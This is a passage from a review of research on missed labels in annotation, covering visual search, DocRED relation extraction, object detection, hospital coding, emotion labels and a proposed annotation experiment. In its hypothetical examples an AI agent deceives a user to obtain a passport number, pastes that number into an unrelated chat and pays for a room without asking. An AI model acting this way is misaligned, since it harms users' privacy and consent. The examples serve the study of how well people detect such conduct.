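These rates count every two-face picture, so they avoid the bias that Becker and colleagues identified. The effect also remained with their correction. Lay participants who had found the easy face found the hard one 46.2% of the time, against an expected 55.4%. The average detection rate across easy and hard faces is equivalent to annotator recall. It fell from about 77% in pictures with one face to 72% in pictures with two for lay participants, and from 82% to 72% for radiologists.

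The search times support the idea that people stop searching early once they have found one target. When lay participants missed a hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing and 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face. For radiologists, the averages were 31.9 and 21.2 seconds. Because of a programming error, the 21.2 seconds included the time radiologists took to report the easy face, so the real gap was probably wider.

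People also differed in how long they kept looking after finding a lone easy face, from 2.4 to 21.2 seconds. Those who looked for longer found more of the hard faces in two-face pictures (a correlation of 0.54), and their detection of hard faces dropped less when an easy face was present (−0.32). The second correlation is more relevant, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. Hollingworth and colleagues call early stopping a substantial cause of the misses, but they didn't test whether making people search for longer would prevent them, and they don't rule out the other explanations. Stopping early was also reasonable, since only 12 of the 36 pictures with an easy face that each lay participant saw had a hard one as well.

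### Up to three targets

Few of these experiments go beyond two targets. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2020), in *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, used up to three, although they were mainly studying how the pupil responds during a search. The 26 people in their analysis had up to ten seconds to search a screen of 30 letters for normally oriented Cs among rotated ones, and then reported how many they had found. Accuracy fell from almost 100% when there were no targets to roughly 80% when there were three. The difference between one target and two was not statistically significant.

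An answer counted as correct only if the total was right, so the score falls as the number of targets rises, for the same reason that exact match does. The claim about label counts predicts a similar pattern. The published averages imply accuracies of about 92%, 88% and 78% for one, two and three targets. If people found each target with a probability of 0.92 and never counted a false one, they would get the total right 85% of the time with two targets and 78% with three. The implied accuracy matches this prediction for three targets and is slightly higher for two.

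### From pictures to transcripts

An annotator's labels are concepts, such as deception, rather than shapes, so the nearest visual equivalent is a search for any member of a category. In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) had 12 people memorise three specific objects and three categories, such as masks or furniture, and then look for them among photographs. When only one target was present, people missed 3.6% of the specific objects and 36.6% of the category members.

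The experiment closest to annotation gives no evidence that finding one target makes people more likely to miss the next. When a display contained one target of each type, people found both 61.6% of the time, close to the 61.4% expected if the searches were independent. When it contained two category members, they found both 57% of the time, above the expected 42.3%. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that finding the first reminded people to look for more. But that result comes from only about 18 displays per person, and people may instead have searched some displays more carefully than others.

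Text also differs from pictures in ways that should weaken some of the causes of missed targets. A half-second lapse in attention hardly matters to someone who can reread the page. Ticking a box records the first label, so the annotator needn't keep it in mind, and the rest of the list reminds annotators who read it what else to look for. Two labels can also apply to the same sentence. If an agent lies to a user to obtain a passport number, an annotator who has spotted the deception has already found the evidence for a privacy breach and only has to recognize it as one. Experiments in which every target has its own place in the picture provide little evidence about that case.

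Early stopping is the cause most likely to carry over to annotation, because it is a decision about when an item is finished and doesn't depend on eyesight. Hollingworth and colleagues suggest that their task encouraged it because the faces were well hidden, people couldn't tell when they had found everything, the searches were long and possibly tiring, time was limited, and few pictures contained two faces. Finding errors in a long transcript shares most of these features. How often items contain more than one target varies between projects, and it may matter a good deal, since people search for longer when they expect another target. Annotators who have learned that most transcripts contain five or six errors have a reason to continue after the first. The loss of labels may be greatest in collections where most items need one label and a few need many.

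## Missed labels found when datasets were annotated again

Nobody knows exactly how many correct labels a real dataset should have, so researchers estimate omissions by annotating the same items again, more thoroughly, and counting the labels that the first round missed. If the first version contains *n*₁ correct labels and the second contains *n*₂, the ratio *n*₁ / *n*₂ estimates reference recall, *r*, the share of all correct labels that the reference labels contain. The estimate is too high if the second round also missed labels, and too low if the second round added false labels or followed broader guidelines.

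### Relations between entities in a document

DocRED is a dataset for relation extraction, the task of listing how the people, places and things in a text relate to each other. Each label is a statement in three parts, such as (*I Knew You Were Trouble*, producer, Max Martin). The documents are Wikipedia passages of about 200 words, and each contains 19.5 entities on average. With 96 types of relation and about 390 ordered pairs of entities, an average document has more than 37,000 possible labels.

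No annotator could check every possible relation in a document, so DocRED took candidates from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from a relation-extraction model. Annotators read the document, rejected the wrong candidates and had to add any relations that were missing.

They added very few. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, had two experts label 96 randomly chosen documents from scratch. The experts checked every pair of entities, which took about half an hour per document, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Including a few DocRED labels that the experts had not marked, the 96 documents had 3,308 relations. DocRED had 1,214 of them, or 37%. Of the 2,141 relations missing from the accepted suggestions, the original annotators had added 47, about 2%. (The paper puts the share they left out at 95.7%, but its own counts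 give 97.8%.)

The 47 additions suggest that annotators were saving effort. In more than 70% of them, the first entity appeared within the first three sentences of the document, while the missed relations were spread almost evenly through the text. About 45% of the additions linked entities in the same sentence, compared with about 20% of the missed relations. Huang and colleagues concluded that annotators picked out a few obvious relations and moved on. The preference for early sentences does look like early stopping, but the preference for single sentences is weaker evidence because such relations are also easier to recognise for someone who reads everything.

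Low effort can explain why annotators didn't add the relations missing from the suggestions, but the software determined which ones were missing. In the article on the actor Michael Imperioli, the labels connect him with *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but not with *Detroit 1-8-7* or *Mad Dogs*, although the text mentions all four series in similar ways. The first two are more popular and have many more links in Wikidata. An annotator who carefully checked every suggestion but added no relations would have missed the same ones.

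Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting DocRED*, re-annotated 4,053 of the documents and called the result Re-DocRED. They also relied on suggestions, but from better software. They divided the documents into four parts, trained three newer models on three of the parts, and had the models propose relations for the fourth, repeating this until every part had proposals. Two people checked each proposal and a third resolved conflicts. The 1,000 documents reserved for evaluation went through a second round with retrained models. Finally, they applied logical rules to add relations that follow from others. For example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling.

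When DocRED was annotated again, the average number of relations per document rose from 12.5 to 28.1 in the training documents and from 12.3 to 34.7 in the evaluation documents. About 65% of the relations in the evaluation documents had therefore been missing. Rules supplied an average of 6.7 of the 22.4 relations added to each evaluation document, such as the reverse of a sibling relation already recorded. An annotator who recorded only one direction hadn't overlooked a fact, so counting these additions overstates how much the annotators failed to notice. Without them, DocRED had 44% of the relations in its evaluation documents (12.3 of 28.0).

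The table compares the evaluation documents with two re-annotations of samples from them, one by Huang and colleagues and one called DocGNRE, a later extension of Re-DocRED.

| Version | Documents | Relations per document |
|---|---|---|
| DocRED | 1,000 | 12.3 |
| Expert labels from scratch | 96 | 34.5 |
| Re-DocRED | 1,000 | 34.7 |
| DocGNRE | 500 | 39.1 |

The experts and the machine-assisted annotators arrived at nearly the same average by different methods, so it is hard to doubt that many relations were missing. The two groups did not necessarily find the same relations, however, and Tan and colleagues criticised the experts' accuracy. In the same 96 documents, they judged that 293 of the 2,057 relations the experts had added were wrong, compared with 76 of 2,067 in Re-DocRED. In one article, the experts had mistaken the years people attended a school for their dates of birth and death.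 Tan and colleagues were comparing a rival's work with their own, but even if they were right about all 293, removing them would only raise DocRED's share from 37% to about 40%.

Re-DocRED is incomplete too. *Semi-automatic Data Enhancement for Document-Level Relation Extraction with Distant Supervision* (Li, Jia and Zheng, 2023) added 2,078 relations to the 17,448 already in its test documents, creating a dataset called DocGNRE. GPT-3.5 generated candidate relations, a second model matched them to DocRED's list of relation types, and people verified the results. Relabeling has also raised the count for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that 33.3% of its images need several labels, compared with 11% to 22% in four earlier relabelings.

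DocRED is strong evidence of missed relations, but none of these projects compared documents containing few relations with those containing many, so the published figures can't show whether recall declined as the number of relations rose. The figures also describe what annotators and software produced together, not the recall of a person working alone.

### Why scores rose by 13 points

Models trained and tested on Re-DocRED scored around 13 F1 points higher than the same kinds of models trained and tested on DocRED. Both the training and test labels changed, so this difference doesn't measure how much the old test labels had underrated the models. Tan and colleagues also trained one model, KD-DocRE, on the old labels and tested it on the new ones, which lets us separate the effects of the two changes.

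| Training labels | Test labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DocRED | DocRED | 64.1 |
| DocRED | Re-DocRED | 47.6 |
| Re-DocRED | Re-DocRED | 78.3 |

Scoring the model trained on DocRED against more complete test labels lowered its score by 16.5 points. Training on more complete labels then raised the score by 30.7 points, for a net gain of 14.2. On the new test set, the model trained on the old labels had a precision of 92% but a recall of only 32%. It had learned to leave relations out because its training labels were incomplete.

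Annotating a dataset again can change which method ranks first, even when the predictions stay the same. In *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, Sun (2026) used the language model GPT-5.2 to extract relations from 998 DocRED documents in eight ways, then scored each set of predictions against both the original DocRED labels and the newer Re-DocRED labels. With the DocRED labels, the best method was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. A method that told the model which logically implied relations were missing from its answer came fifth. With the Re-DocRED labels, that method came first.

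Self-Refine had gained part of its lead by deleting correct answers. Of the relations it deleted, 14% were true according to the DocRED labels and 31% according to the Re-DocRED labels. Its score improved whenever it deleted a true relation that was missing from the DocRED labels. Training can also take advantage of missing labels. Sun used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, to train a smaller model on DocRED. The training raised its F1 by 2.5 points on the original labels but produced no gain on the revised ones.

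### Objects in images

Image datasets can be compared with one another because they differ widely in the number of labels per item. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. These datasets require annotators to draw a box around each object and name its class. For every class, several people took turns marking possible objects with points, and each could see the earlier points and add missing ones. Other people drew the boxes, and then at least 11 people judged what each box contained.

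| Dataset | Images | Objects per image, original | Objects per image, new | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 11,540 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 8.6% |
| KITTI | 7,481 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 60.0% |
| COCO | 5,000 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 40.0% |
| Cityscapes | 3,475 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 5.1% |

Cityscapes has by far the most objects per image but gained the smallest share of new ones. If the number of objects were the main cause of omissions, it should have gained the largest share. But the collections also differ in their guidelines and the kind of scene they show. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, the original annotators did not have to label anything in regions marked "don't care", and COCO's annotators could mark some objects as a group. Penquitt and colleagues counted every visible object in both collections.

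Most of the missing objects were hard to see. When the researchers counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class at least 80% of judges agreed on, the number missing fell from 57.4% of the original total to 2.4% for KITTI, and from 44.1% to 7.3% for COCO. DocRED's annotators, by contrast, missed relations that the text stated plainly.

To check their new labels, Penquitt and colleagues had experts review a sample of images from three datasets and all 500 Cityscapes validation images. The experts found that the new labels still missed about 4% to 12% of visible objects, depending on the dataset. The researchers describe the objects missing from the original labels as mostly small, partly hidden or densely packed. Crowding could make omissions more common in images with more objects, but the researchers did not report miss rates by object count. Boxes also differ from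 labels as counted in other work on this subject, since ten cars need ten boxes but only one label, "car".

### Diagnosis codes for hospital stays

Hospitals summarise each patient's stay as a list of standard diagnosis codes. MIMIC-III, a free database from the intensive care unit of a Boston hospital, averages about 12 codes per stay. Researchers who build automatic coding systems have often treated these codes as the correct answers, although nobody had checked them independently.

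Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, looked for codes that the records support but the hospital did not assign (undercoding). Re-coding every stay by hand would have taken two people about 115 weeks, so the researchers used MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms. They limited it to the 400 most frequent codes and improved it with examples they had annotated by hand. They ran it on the part of each discharge summary that lists the patient's diagnoses and compared the codes it proposed with those on file.

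A qualified coder and a doctoral student then checked 1,580 proposals that had no matching code on file and judged 88% of them correct. The researchers dropped the codes that failed this check. Among the ten codes that the hospital had assigned most often, the share of possibly missing occurrences ranged from 0% to 35%. For high blood pressure, the most common, it was 16%, or 3,312 occurrences. The often-quoted 35% is the highest of these ten figures and is weak evidence of how many codes are missing across the whole database.

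The method can both overcount and undercount omissions. Some mismatches are not omissions. For example, a summary might mention septicaemia in general terms, while the coder assigned the code for a specific form found elsewhere in the record. But the program read only one section of each summary. Even for the 182 codes that it matched at least once, it recovered only about 16% of the hospital's assignments, so it probably missed many omissions.

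Hospital coders also have a different job from annotators who must find every label that applies. Hospitals use the codes for billing and administration, and coders must process a minimum number of cases each day. They are not allowed to infer a diagnosis from a test result if no clinician has written it down, or to code a diagnosis that a clinician calls "possible". Those rules explain few of the gaps that Searle and colleagues found, because the program looked for diagnoses that someone had written down. The gaps were most common for conditions such as high blood pressure, anaemia and chronic kidney disease, which many intensive care patients have but which are rarely the reason for their admission. Time pressure could explain more of the gaps, and so could billing priorities if these conditions made no difference to the bill, but the cause can't be determined from the codes alone.

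Searle and colleagues came closer than the other projects to examining complexity. They found that the number of apparently missing codes rose with the length of the diagnosis list (a correlation of 0.50), and concluded that coders miss more codes in complex cases. But cases that need more codes would have more missing even if coders always missed the same proportion, and a longer list also gives the program more terms to match.

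They also report only a weak correlation (0.17) between the length of the list and the number of codes the hospital assigned. Coders draw on the whole record, but the program saw only one section of it, so the two correlations cover different sets of codes. A fair test of whether coders fell behind as cases became more complex would take only the diagnoses on the list, group the lists by how many codes they call for, and compare the share of those codes that the hospital had assigned. Without that breakdown, MIMIC-III provides evidence that coders omitted codes, but not that they omitted a larger share in complex cases.

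### Who could say this sentence

Annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo label short texts with up to nine attributes of the speaker, such as male, child, parent or vegetarian, so that the company knows which of its fictional characters could plausibly say each one. The Japanese sentence for "My grandchildren are playing a lot" needs two labels, "elderly" and "adult". In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), company researchers compared some of the original labels with revised ones. The original labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female". For example, annotators had failed to apply the "vegetarian" label to the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

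These figures come from a set of sentences that the researchers selected to contain many disagreements. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, label part of the original collection of about 195,000 texts, then chose about two sentences on which the model and the original labels disagreed for every one on which they agreed. This selection makes the annotators' recall look worse than it is in the full collection.

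Suppose a label applies to 1,000 sentences. Annotators mark 900 of them, so their recall is 0.9. A model also marks 900 of the 1,000, and its misses are independent of the annotators'. The two disagree on 180 sentences: 90 that only the annotators marked and 90 that only the model marked. Among those 180 sentences, the annotators' recall is 0.5. Adding 90 randomly chosen sentences from the 820 on which they agreed raises it only to 0.66. Annotators with a recall near 0.5 in a sample made up mostly of disagreements may therefore have a much higher recall on the whole collection.

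Changes to the guidelines also affected the comparison. The researchers expanded the brief original instructions after examining examples. The new definition of "adult", for instance, included professional, financial and civic responsibilities, so an annotator who had correctly followed the old definition could appear to have missed a label. The revised labels used as the answer key are also uncertain, because one trained person per language assigned them and a senior expert reviewed only a selection.

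Gao and colleagues also measured agreement between the old and new labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, but the results are hard to reconcile with their precision and recall figures. Kappa was only 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female". With so few positive cases among the 3,000 sentences, a precision above 0.9 and a recall above 0.8 would give a kappa above 0.8. Only one of the nine labels fell short of that precision, so the kappa values and the precision and recall figures cannot both describe the same labels on the same sentences.

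A change in the rules probably lowered the agreement on gender. Under the new guidelines, annotators should not infer a speaker's gender from their partner's, so "My wife is smart" no longer makes the speaker male. That change would make some of the original labels wrong, which should have lowered precision, not recall.

The revised sentences need about one label each on average, and many need none, so they could reveal little about items with five or six labels even if the sampling were random. Gao and colleagues give results by attribute and language but not by label count. As with DocRED, their figures show that labels were missing, but not that accuracy declines as items need more labels.

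### Psychiatrists and language models

Experts also miss labels. For *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors*, Lorge, Joyce and Kormilitzin (2024) had UK psychiatrists label 6,500 sentences from teenagers' Reddit posts. They used six categories, including trauma and symptoms, most of which had subcategories such as physical or emotional abuse. The researchers compared these labels with GPT-4's and found that the model had often labeled something the psychiatrists had missed. GPT-4 also assigned many labels that the psychiatrists had not, and its precision measured against their labels was 0.55. The researchers did not count how many of the extra labels were correct.

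On subcategories, GPT-4 agreed with the psychiatrists (kappa 0.47) more than the psychiatrists agreed with each other (kappa 0.35). Lorge and colleagues suggest a reason much like the claim about label counts. If a sentence mentions physical, sexual and emotional abuse, a person may record only two of them, while the model is more likely to record all three. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not compare the psychiatrists' recall on sentences mentioning one kind of abuse with their recall on sentences mentioning three.

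## Whether the number of labels is what lowers accuracy

Items that need many labels also tend to be longer, and length alone could make recall fall as the label count rises, even if the number of labels has no effect on annotators. Suppose an annotator reads the first 500 words of every document carefully and skips the rest, and that documents contain one problem per 250 words. The annotator finds both problems in a 500-word document, but only about two of the six in a 1,500-word document. Recall drops from 1.00 to 0.33 as *k* rises from two to six because the document is longer, not because it has more problems. If the longer document had only one problem, placed at random, the annotator would still find it just a third of the time.

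### Spanish news articles

*LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of length and difficulty on the same texts, although its main aim was to compare people with language models. The study used 210 Spanish news articles, averaging 508 words, about a programme that paid the overdue bills of Spanish municipalities. One researcher answered five questions about every article. A second researcher or a research assistant then read the article in full and answered the same questions. When the two disagreed, more of the team joined in until they reached a consensus, which became the reference answer.

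The annotators were 146 students at a Spanish university, who had an average age of 19 and received course credit. Most read three articles each, and the median total time was 17 minutes. Two students gave answers for each article. The table shows how often the experts agreed before discussion and how closely the two students' answers matched.

| Question | Score | Experts' initial agreement | Match between two students |
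|---|---|---|---|
| Which municipalities does the article mention? | F1, averaged over articles | 83.8% | F1 of 0.67 |
| How many does it mention? | Average error in the count | 81.9% | Average difference of 0.79 |
| Does it criticise the municipal government? | Accuracy | 91.4% | 58.1% |
| Who makes the criticism? | Accuracy, with any correct answer accepted | 84.3% | 36.7% |
| Who is the target? | Accuracy, with any correct answer accepted | 84.3% | 35.2% |

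Four language models, the newest from mid-2024, answered the same questions. All four scored higher than the students on every question, though the lead of GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was not statistically significant on the question of who made the criticism.

The students did worse on difficult articles for all five questions. Bermejo and colleagues counted a question as difficult for a given article if at least two of the researchers had initially disagreed about the answer. That definition doesn't separate difficulty from label count, because two experts agree on a list of municipalities only if their lists are identical. Even if each name were just as easy to spot, agreement would be rarer for articles that mention many municipalities, as with exact match, so more of those articles would count as difficult.

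Students and models both did worse on four of the five questions when the article was among the longest tenth, those with more than about 887 words. The exception was listing the municipalities, the question most like finding many labels. Longer articles probably mention more municipalities, so performance on this question should have dropped if recall fell as the number of correct answers grew.

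The result is weak evidence against the claim. The long group had only about 21 articles, and Bermejo and colleagues did not compare articles by the number of municipalities they mention. Place names are also easier to spot than most things annotators look for. Finally, F1 could hide a fall in recall, because a single false answer lowers F1 less when the list is long. Adding one wrong name to a complete list lowers F1 to 0.67 if the article mentions one municipality, but only to 0.95 if it mentions ten.

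Students counted the municipalities less accurately for long articles, but a longer list has more names to miss, so they may not have missed a larger share of the names.

The two questions about criticism could have more than one correct label. If a councillor from the governing party criticised the municipality and the article named the party, both "councillor from the governing party" and the party's name were right. But the form allowed only one answer, and the researchers accepted any correct one, so a student who would have missed the second label wasn't marked down. A second correct label also made the question easier, because a random guess among the seven options would be right two times in seven instead of one. Bermejo and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring probably inflated the results. Two students could also disagree and both be right, which explains some of the low match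 rates on these questions, but it can't explain why two students gave the same answer to the yes/no question only 58.1% of the time.

### Length and difficulty in other tasks

Other studies found little or no effect of text length. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took texts from 14 political science studies and asked for one yes/no judgment about each, such as whether it discussed taxes. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts, as did 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. After adjustment for differences between the 14 tasks, an extra 100 words of text lowered the crowd workers' agreement with the researchers by 0.3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.38).

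*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) also found that length made little difference, in this case for tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement among three annotators, measured by a version of kappa, was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. However, tweets don't vary much in length, and annotators are unlikely to stop halfway through one.

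Neither study asked annotators to find several things in the same text. A reader asked whether a text discusses taxes can often answer "yes" after one clear passage. Finding every label that applies requires reading the whole text, so length should matter more in multi-label tasks than these results suggest.

Difficulty doesn't always lower the quality of people's labels either. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025), three expert researchers wrote their own short label for each of 15 sentences and rated how difficult it was. They then rated the labels, including those from six language models and an agreed reference label. The experts' labels were rated higher on difficult sentences than on easy ones, while the models tended to do better on easy ones. The difficult sentences also tended to be longer.

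The experts apparently read too much into simple statements. For a sentence about asking a voice assistant for the weather, the reference label was "weather", but the experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". The study can't establish a general rule, because it used 15 sentences and the coders themselves were the judges. Agreement was also low, at 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that harder items always get worse labels, since people may take more care when they notice that an item is hard.

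### Fatigue

Abdulmumin and colleagues had three native speakers of Setswana, all students, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. The annotators worked through a training set and then seven batches over about two months. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the sharpest drop between the fourth and fifth.

Two of the three annotators also began to give the same label several times in a row more often, which may mean they were paying less attention. All three got faster, going from about 20 seconds per tweet during training to under 9 by the sixth batch. But speed didn't predict agreement. The largest increase in speed came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and annotators had spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

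The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Annotators who work at the same time may be equally alert and apply the rules in the same way. However, the early batches took days and the last one took a month, so the effect of the time between labels is hard to separate from the effect of how late in the project a tweet was labelled. The later batches also overlapped with university deadlines. Near-perfect agreement within a minute would also be expected if the students sometimes sat together and talked, although the procedure called for independent work and the software hid their answers from each other.

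Fatigue can show up much sooner than that. The students in the study of Spanish news did best on the second of their three articles, which Bermejo and colleagues interpret as learning followed by fatigue. The students may instead have hurried through the last article because they wanted to finish.

Fatigue between items could look like an effect of label count only if items with many labels came later than the others. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator prevents that. Annotators could still tire within an item and miss problems near the end of a 40-minute transcript. Long transcripts would then have lower recall, and because they would often have more labels too, this could look like an effect of label count. The Setswana study can't show how fatigue interacts with label count, because each tweet received one label and the researchers measured agreement, not accuracy.

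### Annotators who mark more or fewer labels

In GoEmotions, a dataset in which annotators could choose any of 27 emotions for a text, most annotators marked about as many labels as other people did on the same texts, but a few marked far more. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) compared 76 annotators with the others who had labelled the same texts. Half of the 76 were within about 0.1 labels per text of the others' average. The lowest marked 0.24 fewer labels per text than that average. The highest marked 1.94 more, but that person was an outlier, and the next highest marked 0.71 more.

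Whether such a habit lowers recall more at high *k* depends on the habit. Some annotators may read "select all that apply" as a request for the main emotion and mark one label every time. Their recall would then be 1/*k*, or 0.33 on a text with three emotions, even if they noticed all three. Others may mark a label only when the evidence is very strong, and could miss the same share of labels at every *k*. Öhman and colleagues report average differences per person, which can't distinguish the two habits. They also warn against treating the differences as stable personality traits.

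Differences between annotators can make accuracy appear to fall as *k* rises when a project pools everyone's answers to form the reference labels. Suppose one emotion clearly applies to each of two texts, and three people mark it on both. On the second text, one generous annotator also marks two doubtful emotions. The pooled reference has one label for the first text and three for the second. The other two annotators score a recall of 1.00 on the first and 0.33 on the second, although they treated both texts the same way. To avoid this, researchers have to determine *k* independently of the annotators they are testing.

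Some annotators leave items unlabelled. Öhman and colleagues also studied three people who labelled emotions in 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of them named an emotion in only 184 passages. This person's F1 score against one of the other two was 0.08 on all the passages but 0.39 on those 184. Blanks had been counted as "no", which made missing work look like disagreement. The 184 passages may also have been easier, since the other two annotators agreed with each other more on them than on the whole set.

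### When a missing label is a defensible reading

An annotator who marks anger but not disgust may have overlooked the disgust. They may also have considered disgust and decided that the passage expresses only anger, or they may understand "anger" broadly enough to cover both. The recorded labels are the same in all three cases, although only the first is an oversight.

The Hemingway labels contain signs of such alternative readings. When one annotator marked fear, another was about 1.5 times as likely as usual to mark anticipation. Yet each of them marked both emotions in a single answer less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as different ways of reading a passage, not as emotions that were both present. If a project pooled their labels for a passage that one marked as fear and the other as anticipation, the passage would have *k* = 2 and each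 annotator would have a recall of 0.5. Ambiguity would have raised the label count and lowered recall, which is the same pattern that would appear if having more labels lowered accuracy.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that much disagreement arises this way. They held out each of the three doctoral students in turn and split the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies where people agreed more overall, the models matched the held-out student on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. On texts that divided the students, the models disagreed with each other about three times as much as on other texts, and the crowd workers also disagreed more.

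People and models may have trouble with the same texts because those texts have several defensible readings, but a crucial sentence in an unlikely place could also cause everyone to make the same mistake some of the time. Changing the rules while keeping the texts the same gives better evidence. For a task about whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and added guidance for mixed cases, and agreement among the three students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64.

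The students were labelling those texts for a second time, so practice may have helped. The crowd workers are a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or new rules. With the new rules, the chance that two crowd workers gave different answers fell from about 0.42 to 0.29. Their agreement with the students rose from 60% to 66%, but this was not statistically significant. Ambiguous rules evidently caused much of the disagreement in this task. However, it was the only one of the 14 tasks whose rules were rewritten, and the researchers chose it because its agreement was low, or at least knew that it was, so the gain may be smaller in other tasks.

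Nakamura and colleagues also propose a way to report results without deciding which reading is right. Suppose that the goal is to estimate the share of *N* texts to which a label applies. Let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if the annotator assigned the label to text *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *A*ᵢ be 1 if the text is ambiguous and 0 otherwise. The lowest possible share treats every ambiguous text as a "no", and the highest treats every one as a "yes":

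lowest share = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *A*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ

highest share = lowest share + (1/*N*) Σ *A*ᵢ

If 100 of 1,000 transcripts are ambiguous and annotators find deception in 300 of the other 900, the true share of deceptive transcripts lies between 30% and 40%. The width of that range equals the share of transcripts that are ambiguous.

Reviewing every text for ambiguity would be expensive, so the researchers use disagreement between models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then correct the prediction with a random sample. Suppose the models flag 80 of 1,000 texts. People review 100 texts chosen at random and find five ambiguous texts that the models had not flagged and two clear ones that they had. Each reviewed text represents ten, so the corrected estimate is 80 + 10 × (5 − 2) = 110 ambiguous texts, which makes the range 11 percentage points wide. Reviewers should call a text ambiguous whenever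 they can't rule out a second reading, because overlooking ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow.

The same reasoning can put a range on missed labels. The 123 labels that all three of Luan and colleagues' initial annotators missed were 8.3% of the final 1,482. Of these omissions, 86 fell under the rule on repeated or stalled progress, which was hard to apply. If all 86 were defensible and the other labels were clear, the annotators missed 37 of the remaining 1,396 labels, or 2.7%. The true figure would be between 2.7% and 8.3%, depending on how many of the 86 were real mistakes.

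The basic version of these bounds accounts for ambiguity but not carelessness, because it assumes that annotators label every unambiguous text correctly. Nakamura and colleagues also describe an extension that relaxes this assumption. If an annotator stops reading before a pasted passport number, they miss a label that nobody would dispute, and the basic range doesn't widen to reflect this.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

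None of the studies above changed the number of correct labels while holding everything else constant. An experiment could do so by adapting the single-target baseline from visual search. Researchers would place the same target problem in texts of equal length that contain zero, two or five other problems (*k* = 1, 3 or 6), then compare how often annotators mark the target.

For example, each text could be an agent transcript with six short episodes. In one episode, which has the same wording and position in all three versions, the agent pastes a user's passport number into an unrelated chat window. The other five each have a harmful and a harmless form of the same length. For instance, the agent might pay for a room without asking the user, or ask first. Switching between forms changes the number of labels without making the transcript longer.

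Several precautions would keep the rival explanations out:

- Each annotator sees only one version of each transcript, in random order, so that memory and fatigue affect all three versions equally.
- The type of target and its position vary between transcripts, with every combination appearing in all three versions.
- Experts agree beforehand on every label that applies, which fixes *k* without using the annotators' own answers.
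- A separate group looks only for the target label. If this group finds it less often when other problems are present, those problems have made the target itself harder to recognise.
- Some transcripts contain no problems, so annotators don't keep searching just because they know that there must be one. Others contain problems but not the target, which shows how often people mark it falsely.

The analysis would count every transcript, regardless of which label the annotator marked first. Detecting a drop from 80% to 72% between two versions would take about 440 judgments per version, assuming the judgments are independent. Fifty-five annotators would provide enough if each read eight transcripts of each version. The rates in the next table are invented to illustrate the possible outcomes.

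| Target found with 0, 2 and 5 other problems | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | Label count doesn't lower recall when length and difficulty are equal |
| 80%, 72%, 61% | Recall falls as the label count rises |
| 80%, 71%, 71% | The presence of any other problem lowers recall, but further problems don't |
| 80%, 84%, 88% | Other problems make annotators more likely to mark the target |

If the rate stayed level, something else, such as longer texts or more ambiguous labels, would have to explain a decline in ordinary data. The rate would also need to stay level in the group looking for a single label, since an easier target could otherwise hide a loss of effort.

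A steady fall in accuracy as items need more labels would support the claim, and the target's position would help to explain the fall. If annotators stop early, they should miss late targets much more often when other problems come first, while their accuracy on targets at the beginning should fall little. A similar fall at every position would suggest another cause, such as a habit of marking only one or two labels. Giving half of the annotators a separate yes/no question for each label would test whether the fall depends on being able to leave boxes blank.

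If the rate fell only between zero and two other problems, the most likely reason would be that annotators search unusually hard until they find something. Recall measured on single-label items would then overestimate recall on items with more labels by about the same amount, whether an item had three labels or six.

A rising rate could mean that finding one problem reminds people to look for more, as Wolfe and colleagues suggested for searches among photographs. It could also mean that annotators who have seen several problems become more willing to tick any box, in which case they would also mark the target more often in transcripts that don't contain it.

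The same experiment would also measure the effect of length if researchers added harmless steps to half of the transcripts to double their length. If recall fell with length but not with label count, a long transcript with one problem would need as much checking as a long transcript with six.

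## How missed labels change precision, recall and model rankings

Most projects combine several people's answers before they score a model, and the rule they use can either repair omissions or add to them. The usual rule is majority vote, which keeps a label if more than half of the annotators marked it. Suppose three annotators each find a correct label with probability *a*, independently of one another. The chance that at least two of them find it is

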